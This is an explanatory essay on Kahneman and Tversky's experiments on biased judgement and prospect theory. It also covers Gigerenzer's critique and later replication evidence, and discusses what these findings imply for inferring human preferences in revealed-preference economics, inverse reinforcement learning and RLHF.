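# Kahneman and Tversky's findings on irrational choice, and what they mean for modelling human preferences

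## What rational choice requires, and how preferences became a target for AI

Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024) and Amos Tversky (1937–1996) were psychologists who showed, in joint work that began in Jerusalem in 1969, that people's judgements and choices depart from the standard theory of rational choice in predictable ways. Psychologists use the word bias for a systematic departure from a stated standard of correct judgement or choice, as opposed to random error. Economists, and more recently AI researchers, try to work out what people want from what they choose. That inference is reliable only if its assumptions about how people choose are correct, and Kahneman and Tversky tested those assumptions.

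### Preferences and the axioms

A preference is one person's ranking of options, such as tea above coffee, coffee above tea, or the two as equal. Scholars have long disagreed about what such a ranking consists of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgement about which option is better, which explains the person's choices. Many economists have taken it to be only the pattern in those choices. A person's choices can differ from their judgement. For example, a smoker who buys a packet of cigarettes and soon regrets it has shown one ranking by buying it but would stand by another. Both rankings can reasonably be called preferences, so it helps to specify each time whether the word means the ranking shown in choices or the ranking the person would stand by.

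Rational choice theory consists mostly of conditions, or axioms, on such rankings. Completeness requires that a person can compare any two options, ranking one at least as high as the other. If preferences are just choices, this holds automatically, since anyone who has to choose will choose. It is less obvious if preferences are judgements. Someone who cannot say whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty does not seem irrational, and many theorists ask only that people could fill such gaps without breaking the other axioms.

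Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The usual defence is the "money pump" argument. Suppose a person has A and would swap A for B and B for C, but prefers A to C. They should then be willing to trade C plus a dollar for A. After three trades, each acceptable to them at the time, they have A again but are a dollar poorer, and the cycle can repeat.

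Independence means that any part two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. Tversky and Kahneman call this cancellation in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). In their example, a person who prefers A to B should also prefer "A if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing" to "B if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing", since both bets pay nothing if it stays dry. The argument is that only one state of the world will come about, so a person can consider the states one at a time and ignore those where the options agree. Many people who find this convincing in the abstract break the rule when they face particular gambles, as the French economist Maurice Allais pointed out in 1953.

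Invariance is the requirement that a choice should not change when the same options are described differently. Theorists rarely list it as an axiom because they already assume it when they write a gamble as a set of outcomes with probabilities. Applying it, however, requires deciding when two descriptions present the same problem. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) grants that this question has no general answer. He and Tversky avoided it by counting only pairs of problems that people themselves, on reflection, regard as effectively identical. The test for invariance therefore depends on the ranking a person would stand by, even though the violations appear in choices.

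Some of these conditions have more authority than others. Tversky and Kahneman ranked invariance and dominance highest. Dominance requires choosing an option that is better than the alternatives in some state of the world and at least as good in every other. They thought transitivity was open to question, and many authors had already given up cancellation. This ranking matters because violating a rule that few people accept is weak evidence of a mistake.

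### Expected utility

Expected utility theory is the theory that a rational person picks the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities, where the utility of an outcome is a number measuring how strongly the person prefers it. For an act A with possible outcomes o:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is the rational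 choice.

If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, with free hands first and a soaking last. But leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice. In the theory, the right choice under risk therefore depends on how far apart the utilities are as well as on their order.

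Where could those come from? The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, proposed getting them from choices between lotteries. Take a person who ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Offer a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, and adjust the odds until the person no longer cares which they get. If that happens when the lottery gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The end points are arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 5 Bangkok would be at 4, which describes the same preferences. (It also follows that one person's numbers cannot be compared with another's without some further assumption.)

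Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem of 1944 gives the conditions under which this procedure is legitimate. A person's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Continuity, the more technical condition, is roughly the assumption that the balancing odds in the holiday example always exist. The person doesn't need to calculate anything, as long as their preferences meet these conditions.

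### From choices back to utilities

The holiday example infers utilities from choices, and economists have built a method called revealed preference on the same kind of inference. Paul Samuelson began it in 1938 with ordinary shopping. If a consumer buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal a preference for the first.

The central result is a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state it, a set of purchases is consistent with a consumer maximising a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if the purchases contain no revealed-preference cycle that includes a strict preference. For example, suppose that in the first week apples cost one dollar and loaves two, and a shopper spends ten dollars on two apples and four loaves. In the second week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends ten dollars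 on four apples and two loaves. Each week, the shopper could have bought the other week's basket for eight dollars. The purchases therefore reveal a strict preference for each basket over the other, which is a cycle, and no utility function in which more is better can produce both choices.

If the choices contain no cycle, such a function exists, and an economist can calculate one from the data. The function fits the ranking shown in the person's choices, but it may not reflect what they value. A shopper who misreads every label in the same way could pass Afriat's test, and the resulting function would still be a poor guide to what that shopper would endorse. To infer what is good for a person from the function, the economist must also assume that people choose what they would endorse. This assumption is easy to grant and to overlook when choices are consistent.

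### Norms and descriptions

A normative theory of choice describes how people should choose, and a descriptive theory describes how they actually choose. Expected utility theory has been used as both. It can be inaccurate as a descriptive theory and still be correct as a normative one, just as people's mistakes in long division don't make arithmetic wrong. But anyone who uses it to infer preferences from behaviour needs the observed choices to satisfy its axioms at least approximately, whether or not people ought to satisfy them.

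The theory of rational choice grew out of the analysis of games of chance, as an account of how an ideal person would choose. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought it had a better claim to be "a logic of choice than a psychology of value". Economists still used it to describe real people, for reasons that Tversky and Kahneman list. People are generally good at pursuing their goals, especially when they have incentives and can learn from experience. Competition favours those who choose well, and a rational minority can sometimes impose rationality on a whole market. The axioms are also so appealing that people would presumably want to follow them.

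These are reasonable arguments, and Tversky and Kahneman answered them with evidence. They held that the deviations were too common to ignore and too systematic to count as random error. They also argued that relaxing the theory's axioms could not solve the problem. Other theorists had responded to violations of independence or transitivity by dropping the violated axiom, so that a single theory could still both describe people's choices and define rational ones. Dropping invariance would not achieve this. A theory that let the wording of a question determine the answer might describe people well, but hardly anyone would accept it as an account of rationality. Tversky and Kahneman therefore concluded that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate".

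### Kahneman and Tversky's problems

The collaboration started when Kahneman invited Tversky to speak to his seminar at the Hebrew University about whether people are good intuitive statisticians. The two men came to doubt that people are, so they tested experts with a questionnaire, which Tversky handed out at a meeting of the Society of Mathematical Psychology. The respondents included the writers of two statistics textbooks. Kahneman recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that these experts greatly overestimated the chance that a result from a small sample would hold up when someone repeated the study.

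Their method hardly changed after that. They made up short questions, looked at their own first answers, and guessed that an intuition that tempted them both would tempt other people too. A typical choice problem was whether to accept a coin toss that wins you 130 dollars on heads and loses you 100 on tails. They gave the problems to groups of respondents, often students answering brief questionnaires in class, and reported the percentage choosing each option. To test invariance, they gave different groups different wordings of the same problem. They usually printed the questions in full so that economists and philosophers could notice themselves making the same errors, and Kahneman thought this did much to spread the work.

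The main dates are these:

- 1974: Tversky and Kahneman published *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) in the journal *Science*. It describes three heuristics, mental shortcuts that answer a hard question by way of an easier one, and the errors that follow from them.
- 1979: Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, set out a descriptive rival to expected utility theory, in which people value gains and losses instead of final states of wealth.
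- 1981: Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, showed that a change of description alone can reverse a majority's choice.
- 1992: The pair published a revised version of prospect theory.
- 2002: The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in its *Press release* (2002), announced that Kahneman would share the Nobel prize in economics with the experimental economist Vernon Smith. Tversky had died six years earlier.

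Kahneman and Tversky looked for questions that people's intuitions get wrong, so their collection of examples doesn't measure how often ordinary decisions go wrong. Kahneman accepted that most judgements and actions are appropriate most of the time. The possibility that students answer carelessly when nothing is at stake is a less serious concern, because the pattern of choices was similar when Tversky and Kahneman ran a version of one of their problems with real payoffs. For the theory of revealed preference, much of the problem is that such choices exist at all, however common they are. Its theorems assume that choices satisfy certain axioms, and these choices violate them in a consistent direction.

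### The same inference in AI

AI researchers arrived at revealed preference through a practical problem. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to score highly on a reward function, a numerical score over outcomes or actions that represents what the system is trying to achieve. For much of what people care about, no one knows how to write that function down. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which addressed the reverse task of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. An example is working out what trade-off between speed and safety would make a person's driving the best available. Ng and Russell posed the problem for "observed, optimal behavior". Assuming that behaviour is optimal lets researchers infer a reward function from it, much as the axioms of rational choice let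 economists infer preferences from choices.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the demonstrations with comparisons. People see two or more outputs of a model and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those answers, and then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences now dominate the theory and practice of AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. They trace both techniques to rational choice theory, since both treat human behaviour as approximately maximising a sum of rewards. The approximation allows for error, usually by assuming that people choose better options more often and that their errors are random,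 but the errors Kahneman and Tversky found were not random.

Suppose a person picks one medical treatment when a leaflet gives survival rates and the other when it gives the matching death rates. No reward function defined on the outcomes alone can rank each treatment strictly above the other, but a learning algorithm that receives both answers will still return a reward function. The person may have a settled ranking that one version of the leaflet obscured, in which case there is still a ranking to find, though finding it is harder than the algorithm's designers assumed. Or the person may have had no ranking until the leaflet prompted one. If people's choices break the axioms of rational choice, it is therefore unclear what the algorithm is learning.

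## Errors in judging probability

In the expected utility formula, a choice depends on the utilities and probabilities of its possible outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky first studied how people judge the probabilities. *Judgment under Uncertainty* argues that people rarely calculate how likely something is and instead rely on heuristics, shortcuts that usually work but sometimes produce large errors in a predictable direction.

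People judge probability in much the same way as they judge distance by eye. They take sharper objects to be closer, which is usually right, but in fog it leads them to overestimate distances. In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman called the general process attribute substitution, in which a person who has to judge one attribute instead judges another that comes to mind more readily.

### Representativeness

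When people are asked how likely a man is to be an engineer, they tend to judge how closely he resembles a typical engineer. This is called the representativeness heuristic. Resemblance is relevant evidence, but it doesn't account for the base rate, which is how common engineers are in his group.

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that the descriptions were of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred, and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer. One described Jack, a 45-year-old with no interest in politics who spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

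The correct effect of the base rate follows from Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is:

O = Q × R

Q is the odds that the person is an engineer before anyone reads the description. R is how many times more likely an engineer is than a lawyer to fit that description, and O is the resulting odds. Nobody knows R for Jack, but it is the same for both groups, so it cancels when one group's odds are divided by the other's:

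O(70 engineers) / O(30 engineers) = (70/30) / (30/70) ≈ 5.44

If people in the 30-engineer group give a description a 50% chance of belonging to an engineer, people in the 70-engineer group should give it about 84%. The average estimates were 50% and 55%.

When respondents had no description, they used the base rates correctly, answering 30% in one group and 70% in the other. One of the five descriptions was of Dick, a married man of 30 who is able, motivated and well liked. These details have no bearing on whether he is an engineer, but the median answer for him was 50% in both groups. An uninformative description was enough to make respondents ignore the base rate, an error called base-rate neglect.

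The experiment doesn't directly show that people relied on resemblance instead of the base rate. The same paper's problem about Tom W., an orderly and rather uncreative student, gives better evidence. One group ranked nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. A second group, of 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.97. Over 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities and education, a field that a third group estimated to be about three times as large.

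### Availability

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. It works because common things are usually easier to recall, but ease of recall also depends on how recent, vivid or famous the examples are.

In one experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, people estimated how many different committees of a given size they could form from ten people. Every committee of two leaves out eight people, who could form their own committee, so the number of possible committees is the same for both sizes, 45. Pairs are much easier to picture, since ten people can be split into five separate pairs, while any two groups of eight must share members. The median estimate was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight.

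Tversky and Kahneman thought the same heuristic explained why drivers temporarily feel that accidents are more likely after seeing an overturned car. They presented this as a common experience, not an experimental result.

### Anchoring

Anchoring fits the idea of substitution less neatly. A person estimating a quantity starts from a number already at hand and decides how far to move from it. They are still estimating the right quantity, but their answer ends up too close to the starting number.

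Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their respondents to get a number between 0 and 100. The respondents said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

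The starting number can also come from a person's own unfinished arithmetic. High school students had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one, presumably because the first few steps give a larger number when the large factors come first. The correct answer is 40,320. Arbitrary numbers can also affect how much people are willing to pay.

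### The Linda problem

Base-rate neglect is a failure to apply Bayes' rule, which many people have never learned. The Linda problem tests a rule that hardly anyone would dispute: two claims cannot be more probable together than either is alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

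This violates the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. In general, the probability that two claims are both true cannot exceed the probability of the less likely one, whatever the two probabilities are and whether or not the claims are connected.

Tversky and Kahneman wrote the description of Linda to resemble a feminist and not a bank teller. Adding "feminist" to "bank teller" therefore makes the statement sound more like Linda, even though adding a detail cannot make a statement more probable. When they replaced the description with "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed this rule.

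Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer would be perfectly sensible. Tversky and Kahneman tried several versions of the problem to deal with this and other possible explanations:

| Version | Respondents | Share breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more probable? | 142 | 85% |
| Rate the likelihood of each from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
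| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 (graduate students with several statistics courses) | 64 | 36% |

The "whether or not" wording makes it hard to interpret the question in a way that would justify the usual answer. It lowered the error rate, but a majority still broke the conjunction rule. The betting version does not use the word "probable".

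Expertise in the subject didn't help much either. Tversky and Kahneman asked physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have them. The physicians tended to rank partial paralysis together with shortness of breath above partial paralysis alone, because shortness of breath is typical of the condition and paralysis is not. Across five such problems, an average of 91% broke the rule that a combination can't be more probable than either of its parts. Of the 62 physicians asked how they had understood the question, 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one among possibly several, so reading "partial paralysis" as paralysis without shortness of breath cannot explain their answers.

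### Gigerenzer's objection

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) that most of these supposed errors do not violate probability theory. Statisticians disagree about what a probability is. Frequentists define it as how often something happens in a long series of cases. Linda is a single person, so a frequentist would say there is no probability that she is a bank teller for people to misjudge.

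Gigerenzer also objected to applying formulas without checking their assumptions. The base rates in the engineers-and-lawyers problem matter only if someone drew the descriptions at random, but the experimenters had made them up. Respondents' only evidence of random sampling was the word "random" in the instructions. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues had respondents draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, the respondents' answers were closer to Bayes' rule than to base-rate neglect.

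Rewording the problem made the error much less common. In 1988, the psychologist Klaus Fiedler found that 91% and 83% of respondents in two experiments broke the conjunction rule when they ranked statements about Linda by probability. When he asked how many out of a group of women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers, the figures fell to 22% and 17%.

People's answers to a medical problem improved in a similar way. In the problem, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. Respondents had to estimate the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. If the test never misses a case, among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that only 12% of respondents got this right with the original wording.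 When the problem gave the same information as numbers of people, and made clear that the sample was random, 76% did.

Kahneman and Tversky replied five years later in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996). They agreed that frequencies can help, as they had reported in their 1983 paper. In that paper's question about a health survey, 65% of respondents gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked for numbers out of 100 men, only 25% made this error. In their reply, Kahneman and Tversky explained that counting people makes it easier to notice that one group is contained in the other.

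If that is right, asking for frequencies should not help when each person sees only one question. Kahneman and Tversky asked Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women who fit Linda's description. Among students who estimated both how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. Two other groups each estimated only one of these numbers. Their median estimates were between 13 and 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for feminist bank tellers. No student had contradicted themselves, but the two groups' estimates were plainly inconsistent with each other.

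Frequency estimates are not reliable in general either. In the 1983 paper, one group estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would find in four pages of a novel, and another estimated how many with "n" as the second-last letter. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7 respectively, although every word ending in "ing" also has "n" as its second-last letter. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people generally give base rates too little weight but do not ignore them, a more moderate position than their early papers suggest.

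Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, denied claiming that frequencies remove every error. He pointed out that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and that in several studies between 20% and 50% of people took "bank teller" to imply that Linda was not a feminist. He also complained that the heuristics could explain almost anything. A researcher can cite representativeness when people neglect base rates, and anchoring when they rely on them too heavily.

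This last complaint seems fair, and it matters to anyone who hopes to correct for people's errors, because they need to know in advance which error to expect. The complaint about norms is weaker when people make bets. In another of the 1983 experiments, respondents chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which can't come up unless the shorter one does. Of 125 students playing for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence, which could only lower their chance of winning, however they interpreted the word "probable".

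### Later evidence

Fiedler reproduced the Linda effect in its original form and also reduced it. How often people break the conjunction rule depends heavily on the conditions. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, reran the problem with mild financial incentives and found that a significantly lower share of people broke the rule than in the original study. The 85% figure is therefore best read as the result for one wording and one group of students, not as a general error rate.

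There is far more evidence on anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found that high and low anchors moved people's estimates apart by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. The effect remained large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But the preprint *50 Years of Anchoring* reports that the effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number or when people have an incentive to be accurate. Anchoring in general has held up well, but its best-known demonstration, the wheel of fortune, relies on a random number, which is one of the weaker kinds of anchor. The original finding that paying people for accuracy makes no difference also looks doubtful.

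Tversky and Kahneman's explanation of anchoring has held up less well than the effect itself. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that people start at the anchor and adjust in one direction from there. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used more than 50,000 estimates and found that the usual ways of scoring how prone individuals are to anchoring are too imprecise to rely on. An observer may therefore know that anchors shift estimates on average but have no good way to correct a particular person's estimates.

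### False beliefs and odd desires

People usually bet on a team because they believe it will win. An observer who sees only the bet has to work out the belief and the desire together, and a mistake about the belief will produce a mistake about the desire.

Suppose a woman can drive to work or take the train. The convenience of driving is worth 2 units of utility to her. An accident would lower her utility by 100,000 units, and the chance of one on any trip is 1 in 100,000, so the risk lowers her expected utility by 1 unit per trip. Driving is still better by 1 unit, so she drives. One day she passes an overturned car. For the next few weeks, the chance of an accident feels to her like 1 in 25,000. The expected loss now seems to be 4 units per trip, so she takes the train.

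Suppose an observer knows the true accident rate and assumes that she does too. The observer can then explain why she takes the train only by getting her preferences wrong. If convenience is worth 2 units to her, she must value avoiding an accident at more than 200,000 units, over twice the real figure. If she values avoiding an accident at 100,000 units, convenience must be worth less than 1. The observer might therefore advise her to move closer to the station, when seeing the accident statistics could be enough to get her to drive again.

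An observer can avoid this mistake by allowing for false beliefs, and some algorithms try to infer beliefs and preferences jointly. The Linda problem is harder to account for. Both bets pay $10, so betting that Linda is a feminist bank teller maximises expected utility only if that is more probable than her being a bank teller at all, which no consistent set of probabilities allows. An observer who assumes consistent beliefs would have to conclude that the person likes betting on feminists for its own sake. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that people have a coherent set of beliefs underneath their errors, so an observer cannot count on finding one.

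Even in this case the confusion is about probability, and there's little reason to doubt that the person wants the $10. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 students the arguments for each sequence in the dice game, 76% picked the correct one. Errors like these make it harder to infer what people want from what they choose, but they don't suggest that people lack settled preferences.

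## Choices between gambles and prospect theory

Respondents had to judge probabilities themselves in the problems about Linda and the engineers, but Kahneman and Tversky stated every probability in their questions about gambles. False beliefs about the odds therefore poorly explain the choices people made, and an observer has to look at how people value a gamble whose odds they know.

### The 1979 problems

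In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The money was imaginary, but the sums were large, since the median Israeli family took home about 3,000 pounds a month. The gamble has the higher expected value, at 3,200, but 80% of respondents took the sure 3,000. Respondents also chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000.

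The second problem is the first with both probabilities cut to a quarter. Under expected utility theory, such a cut cannot change which option is better. If u stands for utility and winning nothing has a utility of 0, the two majority choices imply:

First choice: u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000)

Second choice: 0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), and multiplying by 4 gives 0.80 × u(4,000) > u(3,000)

These two choices contradict each other whatever the utilities are, so a strong dislike of risk cannot explain them. Kahneman and Tversky reported that over half of the respondents violated expected utility theory here. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) point out in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* that the raw data are lost, so nobody can check the exact share.

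Economists call this pattern the common-ratio effect. Kahneman and Tversky attributed it to the certainty effect, people's tendency to underweight outcomes that are merely probable compared with outcomes that are certain. Going from a 100% to an 80% chance of winning means giving up a sure thing, whereas the same proportional cut from 25% to 20% only makes an unlikely win slightly less likely.

Professionals make similar choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index. One option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. Of the managers, 68% chose the sure $25,000. Tversky and Kahneman then replaced the $25,000 that both options paid below 30 points with nothing. Independence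 requires that changing a shared part make no difference to the choice, but 77% now preferred the option with the $75,000 prize. Economists call this second kind of violation the common-consequence effect.

Preferences between gambles tend to reverse when gains become losses, which is called the reflection effect. Kahneman and Tversky asked the same 95 people to choose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble has the worse expected value, at −3,200, but 92% chose it. People who were cautious about gains took risks to avoid a loss, so a general dislike of uncertainty cannot explain the certainty effect.

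The isolation effect is a tendency to ignore what the options share and focus on what distinguishes them. In one problem, 141 people considered a two-stage game that had a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with no prize. Anyone who reached the second stage would receive either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, but they had to choose which before the game began. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, the same choice as in the earlier problem, where 35% chose the 3,000. In the two-stage game, 78% did. Respondents seem to have ignored the first stage because it was the same for both options, and answered as if the 3,000 were certain.

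This result violates invariance, because the two problems offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. It also means that an observer cannot tell whether a person prefers the 25% chance or the 20% chance without knowing how the choice was described to them.

### Editing and evaluation

Prospect theory divides a choice into two phases. In the first, editing, the person simplifies the options. They code each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually their current position. They may round a 49% chance of 101 to an even chance of 100, or merge two 25% chances of 200 into one 50% chance of 200. If a gamble pays at least 200, they may set that 200 aside as a sure gain and consider only the risky remainder. They may also drop parts that the options share, as respondents did in the two-stage game, and reject any option that is plainly worse than another.

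One pair of problems shows why coding matters. Kahneman and Tversky asked 70 people to imagine they had received 1,000 on top of what they owned, and then to choose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. Another 68 people imagined receiving 2,000, and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were choosing between being 1,500 richer for certain and an even chance of being 1,000 or 2,000 richer. In the first group 84% took the sure option, and in the second 69% took the gamble. A utility function defined on final wealth cannot produce both majorities. Respondents evidently ignored the initial gift and considered only the gain or loss that followed.

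In the second phase, evaluation, the person values the edited options and picks the one with the highest total. As in expected utility theory, the total is a sum over outcomes, but a value function v replaces utility and decision weights replace probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman gave specific formulas for both in 1992. The value function is:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^α for losses (x < 0)

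Here x is the amount gained or lost relative to the reference point. The exponent α determines how quickly additional money loses its impact, and λ is the weight on losses relative to gains. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, although later estimates of λ vary. Because α is below 1, the curve flattens in both directions away from zero. Increasing a gain from 100 to 200 therefore adds more value than increasing it from 1,100 to 1,200, and losses follow the same pattern.

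The weighting function is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight it receives. The parameter γ controls how far the weights depart from the probabilities, and they are equal when γ is 1. The median estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At these values, people give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little. For gains, raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds about 0.088 to its weight, roughly ten times as much as raising it from 10% to 11%. Decision weights are distinct from beliefs, so someone who gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.186 can still know that they will win one time in ten.

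These formulas reproduce the majority choices in both problems with 3,000 and 4,000. The value of 4,000 is (4/3)^0.88, or about 1.29, times the value of 3,000. In the first problem, an 80% chance has a weight of 0.607, so the gamble is worth 0.607 × 1.29 ≈ 0.78 times as much as the sure 3,000, which is therefore preferred. In the second problem, the weights are 0.261 for the 20% chance of 4,000 and 0.291 for the 25% chance of 3,000. Relative to the value of a sure 3,000, the gamble on 4,000 is worth 0.261 × 1.29 ≈ 0.34 and the gamble on 3,000 is worth 0.29, so the gamble on 4,000 is preferred.

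Tversky and Kahneman had no comparable formula for editing, and in 1992 they acknowledged that no formal theory of framing existed. Anyone predicting a choice from the equations must therefore first work out how the person understood the options and what reference point they used.

### Why the theory needed a second version

The 1979 theory applied a weight to each outcome's probability separately, which can make a worse gamble look better. Suppose one ticket gives a 10% chance of $100, and another gives a 5% chance of $100 and a separate 5% chance of $90. The second ticket is worse because its holder wins just as often but sometimes wins less. But each 5% chance has a weight of 0.132, for a total of 0.264, while the single 10% chance has a weight of only 0.186. With the values and weights given above, the worse ticket scores 14.5 and the better one 10.7.

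The original theory dealt with this by assuming that people notice and discard plainly dominated options during editing. Critics objected to that assumption. The theory was also hard to extend to gambles with many outcomes.

The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, uses a solution that the economist John Quiggin proposed ten years earlier. For gains, it ranks the prizes and gives each one the weight for the chance of winning at least that much, minus the weight for the chance of winning more. In the example, $100 still receives 0.132, but $90 receives only 0.186 − 0.132 = 0.054. The worse ticket now scores 10.4, slightly below the better one. For losses, the calculation starts from the largest loss and works towards zero.

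The revision made the formula mathematically better behaved, but Tversky and Kahneman conceded that the new version could no longer explain why people sometimes choose dominated options when the problem hides the dominance.

### The fourfold pattern

In prospect theory, a person offered a 10% chance of winning $25 values the $25 at 25^0.88, or about 17.0. The 10% chance has a weight of 0.186, so the gamble has a value of 0.186 × 17.0 ≈ 3.16. The sure amount with the same value is 3.16^(1/0.88), or about $3.70. A person who follows the formula would therefore pay more for the gamble than its expected value of $2.50.

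If the chance of winning rises to 90%, the weight is 0.712 and the gamble's value is 0.712 × 17.0 ≈ 12.1, the same as about $17 for certain. The gamble's expected value is $22.50, so the same person would give up more than $5 on average to avoid the risk.

To estimate the parameters, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students with no special training in decision theory, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer showed them a gamble and a series of sure amounts, and they chose between the gamble and each amount. The point at which they switched gave the gamble's cash equivalent, the sure amount they treated as equally good. In the table, the third column shows the students' median cash equivalents for gambles over $100, and the fourth shows the amounts calculated from the formulas.

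| Gamble | Expected value | Median cash equivalent | From the formulas | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 | Seeking |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 | Averse |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | Averse |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 | Seeking |

People seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. This is called the fourfold pattern. Tversky and Kahneman thought that the extra weight people give to small probabilities helped explain why they buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Loss aversion does not contribute to the pattern, because the loss-aversion coefficient λ multiplies the values of both the gamble and the sure loss, and so cancels out.

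Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of the pattern, but individual answers were not very stable. When students valued the same gamble again at a later session, the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55.

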